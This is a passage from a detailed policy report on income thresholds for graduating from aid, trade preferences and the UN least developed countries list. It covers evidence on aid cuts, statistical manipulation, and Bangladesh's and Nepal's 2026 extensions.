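These checks deal fairly well with the worry about booms, but it is harder to rule out that crossing the threshold changes something besides the volume of aid. Dreher and Lohmann (2015), in *Aid and Growth at the Regional Level*, warn that crossing may be connected with growth for other reasons. One possible reason is that IDA's loan terms harden when a country enters the gap category, while the official statistics counted a dollar of soft loans the same as a dollar of grants. If harder terms slow growth, the method attributes that slowdown to the smaller volume of aid too, and so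 overstates the effect of each dollar.

Government policy is another possible explanation. Tian (2024), in *Does aid induce foreign direct investment*, used the same kind of design on 42 countries from 1987 to 2019. A 1 per cent fall in the ratio of aid to GNI lowered foreign direct investment, as a share of GDP, by 0.9 per cent. Tian also found that governments restricted financial openness when aid fell. Galiani and colleagues found no significant change in the policies they examined, which included civil liberties, inflation and the World Bank's policy ratings but not openness to foreign capital.

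If governments closed up because they lost aid, that is one way losing aid does harm. If crossing the threshold led them to close up for another reason, the estimate mixes the effect of losing aid with the effect of closing up. The distinction matters a good deal to someone measuring what a dollar of aid achieves, but less to a government about to cross, which will experience the combined effect either way.

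### Do later studies agree?

Dreher and Lohmann reused the IDA cut-off to study how aid affects development in regions within countries. They used World Bank projects approved between 2000 and 2011 whose locations were known, and measured development by growth in night-time light seen from space. Their instrument combined a country's crossing of the cut-off with each region's likelihood of receiving aid. Across 478 large regions and almost 8,400 smaller ones in 21 countries, they found no causal effect of aid.

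This is weaker evidence against Galiani and colleagues than it first appears. The regional study covers only World Bank aid, while most of the fall in aid in the country-level study came from other donors. It also leaves out national projects and compares regions within the same country, so it cannot detect a benefit that reaches the whole country, such as a more stable budget. Many projects covered several regions with no record of how the money was split, so Dreher and Lohmann had to divide it by population.

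*Aid and Growth. New Evidence Using an Excludable Instrument* (Dreher and Langlotz, 2015) took a different approach and also found no significant effect of aid on growth. It studied bilateral aid to 97 countries from 1974 to 2013. Coalition governments in donor countries tend to have larger aid budgets, and countries that usually receive aid get the largest increases when those budgets grow. The paper could therefore estimate the effect on growth from changes in aid that came from donor politics rather than the recipient's economy.

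Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Aid effectiveness and donor motives* and concluded that Western aid has either a small positive effect on growth or no detectable effect. Dreher co-wrote the review and both studies above, so the three are not independent, but the review also cites other teams that found no significant effect.

The original finding is better supported on aid than on growth. There is good evidence that donors cut aid after a crossing, and the rules of the regional development banks show how this happens. The estimate that the cuts slow growth by as much as 0.35 points for each point of aid rests mainly on one research design and 35 countries. Those countries had all grown enough to cross, so they may have used aid better than most.

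### Countries dropped by the EU in 2014

The nearest thing to a mass graduation from tariff preferences took place on 1 January 2014, when the EU cut its list of GSP beneficiaries from 177 to 90. This had little effect on most of the countries removed, because 67 of the 87 had other privileged access to the EU market, according to a European Commission memo. The other 20 had to pay normal duties because they had become too rich.

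EUbusiness listed the countries losing EU trade preferences as eight high-income economies, most of them in the Gulf, and 12 upper-middle-income countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Malaysia and Russia. Exports from many of them were forecast to fall by around 1 per cent. Supporters of the reform pointed out that even 1 per cent of Brazil's exports to the EU was worth more than 16 times everything Burkina Faso sold there. Even a small fall in Brazil's exports might therefore have left a lot of room for poorer exporters, though Burkina Faso could have used it only by producing the same goods.

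Pradhan (2025), in *Trading without special treatment*, used a triple-difference method to estimate the effect of exclusion, comparing exports before and after the reform, between excluded countries and those that kept their preferences, and between goods that GSP covered and goods it did not. The third comparison is meant to remove changes that affected all of an excluded country's exports, such as a recession at home. In a working-paper version, *Impact of Losing Preferential Status*, exports of the covered goods fell by 1.6 per cent relative to countries still in the scheme. The chance that an excluded country exported a given covered product at all fell by 0.2 percentage points.

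So the forecast was about right, and the loss was small. But these countries had little to lose. The Gulf states mainly export oil, and the EU charges no duty on crude oil from any country. Standard GSP gives only a small discount on most sensitive goods. Belarus, which was also on the list, had already lost its preferences seven years earlier.

That earlier loss reduced trade much more. The EU withdrew Belarus's preferences in 2007 to punish violations of labour rights, not because Belarus had graduated. *The Impact of Trade Preferences Removal* (Gnutzmann and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan) estimates that trade in the affected products fell by 26 to 29 per cent. Some buyers may have taken the withdrawal as a sign that relations would worsen, which would make the effect larger than that of the tariff alone. Even so, the case shows that losing standard GSP can seriously damage particular industries,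 and an average across 20 mostly richer economies would hide that damage.

### Losses before the threshold

A threshold can also reduce trade while a country is still below it. Under product graduation, an exporter considering a new factory has to allow for the chance that its own success, combined with its neighbours', will raise the duty on its goods.

The 2014 reform removed this threat for GSP+ countries and left their tariffs unchanged. *Go ahead and trade* (2020) estimates that EU imports from those countries then rose by about 45 per cent on average. That is a surprisingly large response to a change in expectations alone, and some of it might reflect the reform's removal of preferences from 20 competitors. Even half that increase would suggest that exporters care a great deal about whether access will last, and that studies of countries already removed miss part of the harm thresholds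 cause.

A temporary loss of preferences can also reduce exports. The economist Shushanik Hakobyan found that developing countries' exports under the US scheme fell when it lapsed for about ten months in 2011, even though importers had good reason to expect the usual retroactive refunds.

Kenya lost duty-free access to the EU for a shorter period, from 1 October until 25 December 2014, because the East African Community had not concluded a trade agreement in time. Kenya's partners in the negotiations were all least developed countries and kept their access under EBA, so the missed deadline did them almost no harm. Kenya was harmed by the delay but could not end it alone. Its flower growers had to pay duties or accept lower prices for twelve weeks. That is too short a time to separate the effect on exports from ordinary seasonal changes, and many buyers probably waited to see whether the talks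 would succeed.

### Forecasts for LDC graduates

Forecasts for countries leaving the UN list vary widely by country. In *Trade Impacts of LDC Graduation* (2020), the WTO and the Enhanced Integrated Framework predicted that Bangladesh's exports would fall by about 14 per cent, by far the largest loss among the countries then approaching graduation.

A rough rule shows why the forecasts differ so much:

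fall in exports ≈ share of exports affected × rise in price including duty × buyers' response

Suppose that the 73 per cent of Bangladesh's goods exports that depend on preferences all came to face a duty of 9.6 per cent, that importers passed it on in full, and that buyers bought 2 per cent less for each 1 per cent rise in price. Exports would then fall by 0.73 × 9.6 × 2, or 14 per cent. For an island with only 5 per cent of its exports under preferences, the same sum gives about 1 per cent. (That the first result matches the WTO's forecast is partly luck, since the buyers' response is an assumption.)

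The forecast for Europe will prove too pessimistic if Bangladesh qualifies for GSP+, which was still closed to it in 2020. If it does not qualify, the outcome could be worse than forecast, because Bangladeshi clothing might lose even the standard preference.

The evidence from earlier graduates is reassuring but limited. No country has returned to the list after graduating, but this is a weak test because the entry rules are so strict that a country could lose an entire export industry and still not qualify. The CDP's monitoring might have provided better evidence, but most governments did not send the reports the CDP asked for.

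The available evidence also suggests that these countries had less at stake. Several of the small islands depend largely on tourism, which faces no tariffs. Botswana exported diamonds and Equatorial Guinea exported oil, neither of which needs trade preferences to enter rich markets.

Maldives is a partial exception. It left the list in 2011 and kept EBA until the end of 2013. By then its income was too high for standard GSP, so its fish exporters went directly from paying no duty to paying the EU's full duties, which are 24 per cent on canned tuna. Their tariff increase was larger than the one Bangladesh's garment makers face. The national economy could absorb it because most of its foreign earnings came from tourists. Bangladesh has no second industry of that size, and its garment factories employ millions of people. Laos, which exports some clothing, may be a better comparison once its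 EBA access ends.

### Do countries open up after losing preferences?

*The Perversity of Preferences* (Özden and Reinhardt, 2005) found a benefit in losing preferences. It compared the trade policies of 154 developing countries between 1976 and 2000. Countries that the United States had dropped from its GSP scheme went on to adopt more open policies than countries that stayed in.

Their explanation is domestic politics. In ordinary trade negotiations, a government cuts its own tariffs in return for access abroad, so its exporters have a reason to lobby against protection at home. Preferences give exporters that access without tariff cuts in return, so they have less reason to oppose the firms that want protection. When the preference ends, exporters need negotiated access again and start to press for lower tariffs at home.

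The argument is plausible, and it fits the hope in the GATT's Enabling Clause that developing countries would take on more obligations as they grew. But cause and effect are hard to separate, because the United States did not choose countries at random. South Korea and Taiwan, which it removed in 1989, were successful exporters with good reasons of their own to liberalise, and the United States was directly pressing them to open their markets. Some governments may therefore have been moving towards freer trade before they lost their preferences.

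Özden and Reinhardt tried to correct for this statistically, but their correction depends on how well they modeled why the United States removed some countries and kept others. Removals based on income alone would be a cleaner test because a president has little choice about them. But there have been few, and they involved countries as different as Seychelles, Uruguay and Venezuela.

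## Does income per head measure readiness, and do governments distort it?

An income rule for graduation can fail because the income figure is wrong, whether a government misreported it or statisticians missed part of the economy. It can also fail when the figure is accurate but a poor guide to what graduation should depend on, such as whether a country can borrow at market rates or keep its children in school. There is some evidence that governments misreport income deliberately, but the largest known errors seem to have been honest mistakes.

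### Do governments understate income to keep aid?

A government near IDA's income cut-off has a reason to appear poorer than it is, since aid tends to fall after a country crosses it. It also has some ability to do so, because the World Bank calculates GNI per capita largely from accounts that national statistical offices compile.

Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs that governments understate income per head to stay below the cut-off. Without manipulation, roughly as many countries should report incomes just above the cut-off as just below it. A cluster just below would suggest that some governments had understated their figures.

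The study compared two versions of the same data: the World Bank's downloadable database, which the Bank revises as better information comes in, and old printed editions of the World Bank Atlas, which are closer to what officials saw at the time. The printed figures showed a suspicious pattern only among countries that depended on aid, and the pattern did not appear in the revised figures.

The finding held up under different statistical models but was somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries. In a 2014 working-paper version, *Are Development Statistics Manipulable?*, Kerner and colleagues called their results "more suggestive than definitive".

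Knack and colleagues also tested for a cluster below the cut-off, but neither they nor Galiani and colleagues found evidence of one. The results do not necessarily conflict. A few aid-dependent countries could slightly understate their incomes without leaving much trace in a test that covers every IDA borrower, and later revisions could remove that trace.

But those revisions come too late to protect a graduation rule, because the World Bank does not change its income groups mid-year. A government that understated its income for two years and then corrected the figures would still have spent two extra years in the lower category.

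### What night lights suggest

Most governments would usually rather look successful than poor. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares official GDP with satellite measurements of night-time light, which is much harder for a government to alter than its accounts. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and uses Freedom House's ratings to measure how authoritarian each country is.

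In simplified form, the method estimates this equation:

log GDP = *b* × log lights + *c* × autocracy + *d* × (autocracy × log lights) + controls

The controls include a constant for each country and each year. The important number is *d*, which is above zero if the same growth in light goes with more reported GDP growth in an autocracy than in a democracy. Suppose that 10 per cent more light goes with 3 per cent more reported GDP in democracies and 4 per cent more in autocracies. Either the two kinds of economy use light differently, or a quarter of the autocracies' reported growth is false.

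Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent.

An earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), describes a test around the IDA cut-off, using data to 2008. It covers 82 low-income countries that were receiving IDA money at the start of the period, 27 of which later crossed the cut-off. Autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light, but only after crossing the cut-off. Martinez argues that autocrats had avoided exaggerating growth for fear of losing aid, and no longer had this reason once their countries had crossed.

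This fits the idea that governments adjust their figures to suit their interests, but the IDA test has weaknesses. Martinez treats countries above the line as ineligible for further aid, but most stay eligible for years. The crossing date also comes from official income figures, so a government that began exaggerating for some other reason, such as an approaching election, might cross the line because of the exaggeration. And 27 crossings are not many to divide between more and less authoritarian governments.

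The broader finding about autocracies is stronger. It changed little when Martinez allowed for differences in farming, oil, urbanisation and access to electricity. The gap also appeared in investment and government spending, which statisticians estimate largely from the government's own records, but not in household consumption, exports or imports, which they can check against surveys or trading partners' figures. That pattern would be odd if autocracies simply used light differently.

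The satellite data are a further concern. *Lost in Translation?*, a review of economic research on night lights, warns that economists have been slow to adopt newer, more accurate images. But it describes the older images as least suitable for small areas, and Martinez compares whole countries.

### Ghana's revision

In November 2010 Ghana announced that its GDP was $25.6 billion, not $15.7 billion. The statistical service had rebased the national accounts, updating the picture of the economy behind its estimates. Services such as telecoms turned out to be much larger than previously thought, according to the Center for Global Development's *Ghana Says, Hey, Guess What?* (2010).

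Ghana's measured income rose by about $500 a head overnight. The increase moved the country past the IDA cut-off and led to what the Center for Global Development called unexpectedly rapid plans for graduation. IDA was Ghana's largest donor at the time, so the government had published a figure that put its main source of cheap finance at risk.

The revision looks like an honest correction. Ghana's government statistician, Grace Bediako, said it followed international practice and used newly gathered data, MyJoyOnline reported in *Ghana attains middle income status*. Nigeria had also greatly underestimated its GDP, and raised its estimate by 89 per cent in April 2014, according to the International Trade Centre's *Interrogating Africa's development numbers* (2016).

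Errors of this size are much larger than anything the research on manipulation has found. If an economy grew by 5 per cent a year and its government exaggerated that growth by 35 per cent, it would take about 28 years to inflate reported GDP by 60 per cent. Ghana's old figures were wrong by that much without any known attempt to deceive. The error also helped Ghana by keeping it below the cut-off for longer.

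Ghana lost less than the announcement suggested it might. MyJoyOnline reported that the World Bank's country director said funding would continue for at least a while. Thirteen years later, Ghana was still eligible for IDA finance.

### Why a government may want to look richer

Ghana had long wanted middle-income status. A 1995 government plan aimed to reach it within a generation, according to Moss and Majerowicz in a paper for the Center for Global Development. Ghana reached it a decade early through the rebasing. More recently, the finance ministry expected another rebasing to lift Ghana into the upper-middle-income group, according to Africa Briefing's *Ghana to reach higher middle income status*, but the World Bank did not move Ghana up in July 2026.

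Governments also want to impress their own citizens. Martinez found that exaggeration in autocracies was greater when growth was weak, and that in the least free countries it rose by more than half in the year before an election. A leader who faces a vote or a coup now may worry less about losing some cheap loans several years later.

Revising GDP upward may do little to impress investors. It lowers the ratio of debt to GDP, but it gives the government no more money to repay the debt, and it also lowers tax revenue as a share of GDP. If a revision raises GDP by 60 per cent, a debt of 60 per cent of GDP falls to 37.5 per cent, and tax revenue of 16 per cent of GDP falls to 10 per cent. Standard & Poor's left Ghana's credit rating unchanged after its GDP was revised, citing the country's deficits, debts and unpaid suppliers (S&P Global Ratings, *Ghana Sovereign Ratings Not Affected By GDP Rebasing*,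 2010).

### Bangladesh's disputed figures

In Bangladesh, some worried that overstated growth had led the country to qualify for graduation too soon. In mid-2024 the central bank corrected export figures that had been too high by nearly $14 billion over ten months. Sheikh Hasina's government fell that August, and the interim government asked a committee under the economist Debapriya Bhattacharya to examine the state of the economy. In its white paper, published in December 2024, the committee concluded that the old government had inflated growth, but it still saw no reason to postpone leaving the LDC list. Business groups that wanted a delay argued that the country had qualified on unreliable numbers.

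The white paper was probably right about eligibility, because the country would fail the income test only if its true income per head were 54 per cent below the UN's 2026 figure of $2,921.

Even if Bangladesh's government had reported growth of 6.5 per cent a year for fifteen years when the true rate was 4.5 per cent, true income would still have been about $2,200, well above the $1,346 threshold. Bangladesh had also passed the other two tests, so it would have qualified even if it had failed on income.

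The business groups had a better case on readiness. Bangladesh stands to lose garment exports when its preferences end, and a government that had overestimated its exports by billions of dollars may also have overestimated how well its factories would cope. But even with perfect data, the LDC criteria do not measure how well factories would cope.

### What a correct figure leaves out

The World Bank considers GNI per capita a coherent indicator of relative poverty but acknowledges that it does not fully summarise a country's development. The Bank's figures for six blend countries show how much other measures of development can vary at similar incomes. The human capital index in the last column estimates how productive a child born today will be as an adult, compared with someone who has complete education and full health.

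| Country | GNI per capita, 2022 | People living on less than $2.15 a day | Human capital index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | $1,580 | 3.4% | 0.41 |
| Republic of Congo | $2,060 | 52.6% | 0.42 |
| Nigeria | $2,140 | 31.5% | 0.36 |
| Kenya | $2,170 | 22.3% | 0.55 |
| Uzbekistan | $2,190 | 25.0% | 0.62 |
| Papua New Guinea | $2,730 | 32.1% | 0.43 |

Congo, an oil exporter, has an income per head 30 per cent higher than Pakistan's and about fifteen times the rate of extreme poverty. Nigeria, Kenya and Uzbekistan have incomes per head within $50 of one another, yet a child in Uzbekistan can expect to be far more productive than one in Nigeria. The poverty figures are estimates, but their errors are hardly large enough to explain gaps like these.

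Kwakye (2023), in *Ghana's Middle-Income Reality Check Part I*, similarly objects to Ghana's promotion, arguing that income per head is too narrow a test. He finds that Ghana's economic performance lagged behind that of Malaysia and South Africa, though these are demanding comparisons for a country that had only just left the low-income group.

A paper from the Center for Global Development on eligibility for official aid argues that income is the best single benchmark and that other plausible indicators add little new information. It proposes measuring income at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country, rather than by the Atlas method.

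Both views can be right. Across the whole range from Burundi to Brazil, richer countries generally have healthier and better educated people, so income predicts most of the other differences between countries. Income is less useful for graduation decisions, which concern countries close to a single threshold. Those countries have nearly the same income, and most of the differences that matter between them are in other things.

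### Equatorial Guinea and Guyana

Oil can raise a country's income much faster than its development. Equatorial Guinea left IDA in the 1999 fiscal year, after large oil discoveries had raised both its income and its capacity to repay debt. The World Bank notes that its very small population made the rise in income per head steeper.

Equatorial Guinea stayed on the UN's list of least developed countries until 2017, when it left on income alone. It had not reached the threshold for human assets, the UN's measure of health and education. The income-only rule does not check whether a rich government has spent its money on improving them.

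Equatorial Guinea's exit from IDA is easier to defend than its exit from LDC status, because by then it could borrow elsewhere. Keeping it eligible for IDA would have taken funds from poorer countries to make up for a government that was not spending its own oil revenue on schools and clinics. Low human assets, however, are part of the reason for granting LDC status, and Equatorial Guinea's were still low when it left the category.

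In Guyana, by contrast, income was a good guide to readiness. The World Bank put its income at $15,050 a head in 2023, more than eleven times the IDA cut-off, and its extreme poverty rate at below 3 per cent. The country is expected to have more than 11 billion barrels of recoverable oil, so its income is unlikely to vanish soon. But Guyana kept its access to IDA because IBRD had yet to assess its creditworthiness.

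### Would several criteria help?

Additional criteria capture some of what income misses. They also make a false income figure matter less, as in Bangladesh, where the other two criteria were enough to qualify for graduation.

But adding criteria does not end manipulation, because governments can misreport social statistics too. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compared official figures from several African countries with independent household surveys. Governments overstated vaccination rates when an aid programme paid for results. Official school enrolment also diverged from survey estimates once schools received a grant for each pupil.

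Under the UN's rule, a country that passes exactly two of the three tests can stay on the list by failing either one, unless its income is high enough to qualify it for graduation alone. Most graduates have passed exactly two. A government in that position has two figures it could understate to avoid graduating, whereas a single income test would give it only one.

Debt and vulnerability to shocks can delay graduation for decades. Dominica, Grenada, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines have been blend countries for more than 35 years. By 2022 their incomes per head ranged from $8,460 to $11,160, but they remained in IDA because of their debts and their exposure to shocks. These islands will always be exposed to hurricanes, so a test of vulnerability can postpone their exit indefinitely unless it measures how well they cope.

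### Averages and consecutive years

Using several years of data guards against a brief boom or a temporary jump in the currency, but not against an error that affects every year, such as Ghana's missing services, or against steady exaggeration.

How a rule combines several years of income data also affects how easily a government can cheat. Suppose the threshold is $1,300 and a country's true income per head is $1,350 for three years running. Under a rule like the EU's, which requires three consecutive years above the threshold, the government can restart the count by reporting just under $1,300 in one year, which is less than 4 per cent below the truth. Under a three-year average like the UN's, it would have to report less than $1,200 in one year, which is more than 11 per cent below the truth. Statisticians elsewhere would be more likely to notice the larger gap.

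The average has the opposite weakness, because a single exceptional year can lift a country above the threshold. Incomes of $1,200, $1,200 and $1,700, for example, average $1,367. One such year would not satisfy a rule that requires consecutive years above the threshold.

Using a three-year average or a three-year count adds little delay. In a steadily growing economy, the average crosses the threshold about a year after income does, and the count finishes two years after the first year above the threshold. Most of the delay in the UN's process comes from its reviews and preparatory period.

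### Measurement by an outside body

Because the World Bank calculates income per head, a government can't choose a convenient exchange rate or its own definition of income. This guards much less against false entries in the national accounts, because the Bank starts from those accounts. Martinez's results for trade and household consumption suggest that outside checks work best when they reach the raw data.

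Standards for publishing data may also help. Countries that join the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard agree to rules on producing and releasing statistics. Martinez found no sign that autocracies in the group exaggerated more than other members, probably because governments join when they have little to hide. The least free members did appear to exaggerate less after joining, but there were only six of them.

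Waiting for revised data would be another safeguard, but a slow one. Revisions should catch the kind of understatement that Kerner and colleagues found in the printed figures, but they might not correct exaggerated growth. When Martinez compared editions of the World Bank's data published between 2005 and 2017, the gap between autocracies and democracies had not narrowed. A household survey with independent supervision would cost more but cause much less delay, since it could be done while the country was still below the threshold.

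## How have states delayed or avoided graduation?

States that want to keep a favourable status have usually asked for more time, and at the UN they have usually got it. Bangladesh met every criterion for leaving the LDC list, but in October 2026 it obtained a three-year extension. In other organisations, a country may not need to ask. It can keep borrowing from IBRD after its income passes the graduation threshold, and it can call itself a developing country at the WTO for as long as it likes.

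### Bangladesh before the request

Bangladesh met all three criteria for leaving the LDC category in 2018 and again in 2021. On 24 November 2021, the General Assembly gave Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal five years to prepare instead of the standard three, according to the United Nations' *Graduation of Bangladesh, Lao People's Democratic Republic and Nepal* (2021). The text called this exceptional and left the CDP to consider in 2024 whether the three countries needed still longer. News reports often say that Bangladesh was due to leave in 2024 and gained two years because of the pandemic, but the General Assembly never set a 2024 date, which is only when the standard period would have ended.

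In 2024 the UN Committee for Development Policy (CDP) concluded that Bangladesh did not, but it recommended that the government finish its smooth transition strategy within the year (CDP 2024). The United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status* dates the final version to February 2025, 39 months into the 60-month preparatory period. The fall of Sheikh Hasina's government in August 2024 explains part of the delay, but the preparatory period was already more than half over by then.

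In its report for 2024, the Government of Bangladesh (2025) told the UN Committee for Development Policy (CDP) that it was still on track to graduate in November 2026. The CDP (2025) found that the country had kept decent margins above all three thresholds.

### A new government asks for three years

Business groups in Bangladesh campaigned for a delay during 2025. The interim government seemed at first to favour one, then decided not to pursue it, according to Fahmida Khatun, head of the Dhaka research institute Centre for Policy Dialogue, in *Deferring Bangladesh’s LDC graduation and the road ahead* (2026). In November 2025 the government again confirmed to the CDP that Bangladesh was on track to graduate. But before leaving office, it advised its elected successor to explore an extension to 2030 together with Nepal and Laos, the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reported.

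The Bangladesh Nationalist Party took office on 17 February 2026. The next day the head of the government's Economic Relations Division wrote to the CDP's chair, José Antonio Ocampo, asking to move the exit to 24 November 2029. The interim government had advised sending the request before the CDP's annual session, which was less than a week away. Officials had evidently been preparing for the request before the election.

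In the letter, the government argued that nine shocks, from COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine to irregularities in the country's banks, had "seriously disrupted" the five-year preparatory period. It said ministers and officials had spent those years stabilising the economy and had little time or money left for the reforms that graduation required. It also warned that suddenly losing trade preferences would hurt a country so dependent on garments, especially as competitors were signing their own trade agreements.

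Bangladesh could support its case with a readiness assessment by the UN office that represents the least developed countries, which concluded that repeated crises had disrupted the country's preparations. According to Prothom Alo, the office also indicated that Bangladesh could use the crisis-response part of the CDP's monitoring system to seek more time. The same assessment, as summarised in the United Nations' *Bangladesh Graduation Readiness Assessment*, found that the country exceeded all three graduation criteria by significant margins.

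### What the CDP concluded

The CDP completed its crisis assessment in May 2026 and sent it to the government at the start of June. The CDP confirmed that Bangladesh was far above the thresholds and saw very little risk that it would fall below any of them in the near or medium term. Even during the years of crisis, the human assets index rose from 75.4 in 2021 to 79.4 in 2026, and the vulnerability index improved from 27 to 23.7.

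The committee had already considered four of the nine shocks in 2024, when it saw no need for an extension. LightCastle Partners, a consultancy in Dhaka, lists the five that had emerged or grown worse since then:

- conflict in the Middle East and the Red Sea
- uncertainty over trade rules
- newly reported irregularities in the banks
- the change of government after the 2024 uprising
- a shortage of aid for the 1.09 million Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh

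Two of these became much more serious only after the government had requested its extension. War broke out in Iran on 28 February, ten days after the letter, and threatened liquefied natural gas supplies from Qatar, which provides 78 per cent of Bangladesh's imports of the fuel. In March, the WTO conference failed to agree on longer benefits for LDCs. The government could not have relied on either event when it decided to ask, but both had strengthened its case by the time the CDP judged it.

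The CDP found an extension appropriate, provided that Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reform. It wanted the government to stabilise the financial sector, collect more tax and spend more on helping the economy change. Without such progress, the committee could not see how extra time would help, according to Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms*.

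The CDP did not endorse the three years that Bangladesh had requested. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) quotes it as writing that "a shorter extension of the preparatory period would appear more conducive" to a sustainable graduation. The committee acknowledged that all five earlier extensions had also been three years and that the outlook was unusually uncertain. But a longer extension would also make a country so far above the thresholds wait longer for the benefits of graduating, which in the CDP's view included ending its dependence on preferences and moving into more productive industries. People involved in the process told Prothom Alo that they expected an extension of one or two years.

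On 2 June the government announced that the CDP had taken a "positive position" on its request to extend the period until November 2029. The CDP had supported an extension, but not the length requested. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later repeated the government's version, writing that the CDP had recommended three-year extensions for both Bangladesh and Nepal.

### The General Assembly grants the full three years

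On 10 June, Ocampo told the Economic and Social Council that the CDP considered an extension appropriate "provided that Bangladesh advances significantly on domestic reforms", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Economic and Social Council* (2026). No delegation asked to speak about it. On 21 July the Council took note of the CDP's conclusions and recommended that the General Assembly act before 24 November.

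Bangladesh meanwhile sought support from other governments. The prime minister, Tarique Rahman, wrote to the UN secretary-general in April, and a junior foreign minister asked Spain's ambassador for support shortly before the Assembly met, according to Bonik Barta's *Bangladesh seeks Spain’s support on LDC graduation ahead of UNGA*.

The Assembly agreed to the extension on 29 October. Uruguay introduced the draft on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and nobody opposed it. *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* reports that France, Canada and Ireland (speaking for the EU) supported the extension but stressed that Bangladesh had to press ahead with reform.

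Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, chaired the meeting as president of the Assembly. Nepal's ambassador, Lok Bahadur Thapa, was president of the Economic and Social Council for the session in which it referred both requests, according to IISD's *ECOSOC President Outlines 2026 Session Priorities for Delivering Better* (2025). These posts rotate among regions, and with no opposition in the Assembly, a president had little to influence. Still, an outsider who suspected favouritism would find the coincidence hard to ignore.

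The reform condition has little force. LightCastle Partners notes that Bangladesh faces no formal penalty for failing to carry out the reforms, and that its graduation will depend only on the three criteria. The CDP has warned that it will not support another extension, but LightCastle seems too confident in concluding that this makes 2029 a hard deadline. The Assembly has just granted a longer delay than the CDP preferred, and a country can appeal to the Assembly without the CDP's support, as Angola did.

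### Exporters and economists

Garments earn about 85 per cent of Bangladesh's export income and employ more than four million people, most of them women, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Forecasts of the losses from graduation run to billions of dollars a year. Exporters could also point out that they would face stronger competition as their own trade advantage ended. The EU and India finished negotiating a trade agreement in January 2026, and Viet Nam's remaining EU tariffs are due to reach zero in January 2027.

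The timing was less urgent than this suggests, at least in Europe. Because EBA access continues after graduation, an exit in November 2026 would not have raised EU duties on Bangladeshi garments until late 2029. Bangladesh also signed an agreement with Japan in February 2026 that gives about 97 per cent of Bangladeshi exports duty-free access. In the United States, another large market, Bangladeshi clothing has no LDC preference to lose. The government's warning of a sudden loss therefore applied mainly to importing countries with no transition period of their own.

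Bangladesh's drug makers had a better argument about the timing of graduation than its much larger garment industry. WTO members have not agreed on a transition period for the LDC exemption from drug patents, so Bangladesh would have lost the exemption on the day it left the LDC category in November 2026.

Several Bangladeshi economists were sceptical of a delay. Khatun argued that the evidence made a deferral hard to justify, because earlier extensions had followed shocks that substantially reversed a country's progress, while Bangladesh was still above every threshold. She wanted the government to concentrate on tax, regulation and new export industries whatever the UN decided. Moniruzzaman, a doctoral researcher writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, objected that a deferral "changes the deadline, not the work". He argued that Bangladesh had made too little use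 of its first two extra years, and that wasting a second extension would deter investors.

Others saw a case for more time, even though the criteria offered little support. Mustafizur Rahman, another economist at the Centre for Policy Dialogue, told Prothom Alo that the country had been through an upheaval and an election and might need longer to make its exit last. Debapriya Bhattacharya, who led the 2024 white paper and sits on the CDP, called the committee's recommendation an exceptional opportunity and urged the government to send the UN a reform plan that others could monitor.

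National poverty had indeed risen, from 18.7 per cent in 2022 to 21.4 per cent in 2025, and growth had slowed sharply. But some of the problems in the government's letter had built up over many years. LightCastle reports that the tax authority had missed its original revenue target for 14 years in a row. The share of bank loans in default reached 32.3 per cent in March 2026, which Moniruzzaman blames on decades of politically directed lending. Unlike a fuel shortage, the banks' problems will not go away if the country waits.

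Bad loans rose again in the first quarter of 2026, while the CDP was considering the request. The government has since set up a committee under the finance minister to track reforms each month, and the World Bank approved $450 million in June to strengthen the financial sector. The Centre for Policy Dialogue's *Three-year LDC extension could give Bangladesh vital time for export reform* reports a discussion at which one speaker complained that garment firms had neglected technology and productivity. If he was right, the firms that pressed hardest for more time had used their existing time poorly.

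### Nepal follows

Nepal, also under a new government, asked for the same three-year delay on 15 May 2026. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal will seek delayed LDC graduation citing economic constraints* (2026) quotes an official who cited the loss of preferences, tensions in West Asia, pressure from the private sector, and Bangladesh's request. The official estimated that Nepal needed at least two to two and a half years.

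The fourth reason would matter to other countries on the list. If Bangladesh kept its duty-free access while Nepal gave up its own, Nepali clothing and carpet makers would be at a disadvantage to a much larger neighbour. Each extension can therefore give the next country a reason to ask for one.

Nepal's economy was weak. IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026) reports that the World Bank projected growth of only 2.3 per cent for the fiscal year that ended in July 2026. Officials also warned that losing preferences could cut employment in productive sectors by as much as 35 per cent. That figure is hard to reconcile with an earlier estimate by the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the UN and the WTO, that tariff changes would reduce Nepal's exports by 4.3 per cent.

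Nepal had a better claim than Bangladesh in one respect, because it had qualified while still very poor. OnlineKhabar, a Nepali news site, puts Nepal's income at $745 a head in 2018, about 61 per cent of the UN's threshold at the time. Nepal qualified on human assets and vulnerability instead. A government that qualifies this way has less money to replace the benefits it loses.

The CDP supported an extension for Nepal if the government linked it to "a clear and time-bound plan" for revising its transition strategy, according to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*. The Assembly then gave both countries the same graduation date in one resolution, although their incomes, industries and reasons for an extension differed.

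### Earlier delays

The General Assembly had extended a preparatory period five times before 2026. Kiribati and Tuvalu have instead stayed on the list because the Economic and Social Council has never endorsed the CDP's recommendations that they leave. The table covers all nine countries.

| Country | Main reason given | Length of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives | Tsunami of December 2004 | Three years | Left in January 2011 |
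| Samoa | Tsunami of September 2009 | Three years | Left in January 2014 |
| Vanuatu | Cyclone Pam, 2015 | Three years | Left in December 2020 |
| Angola | Fall in oil prices and a long recession | Three years at first | Still on the list, with no exit date |
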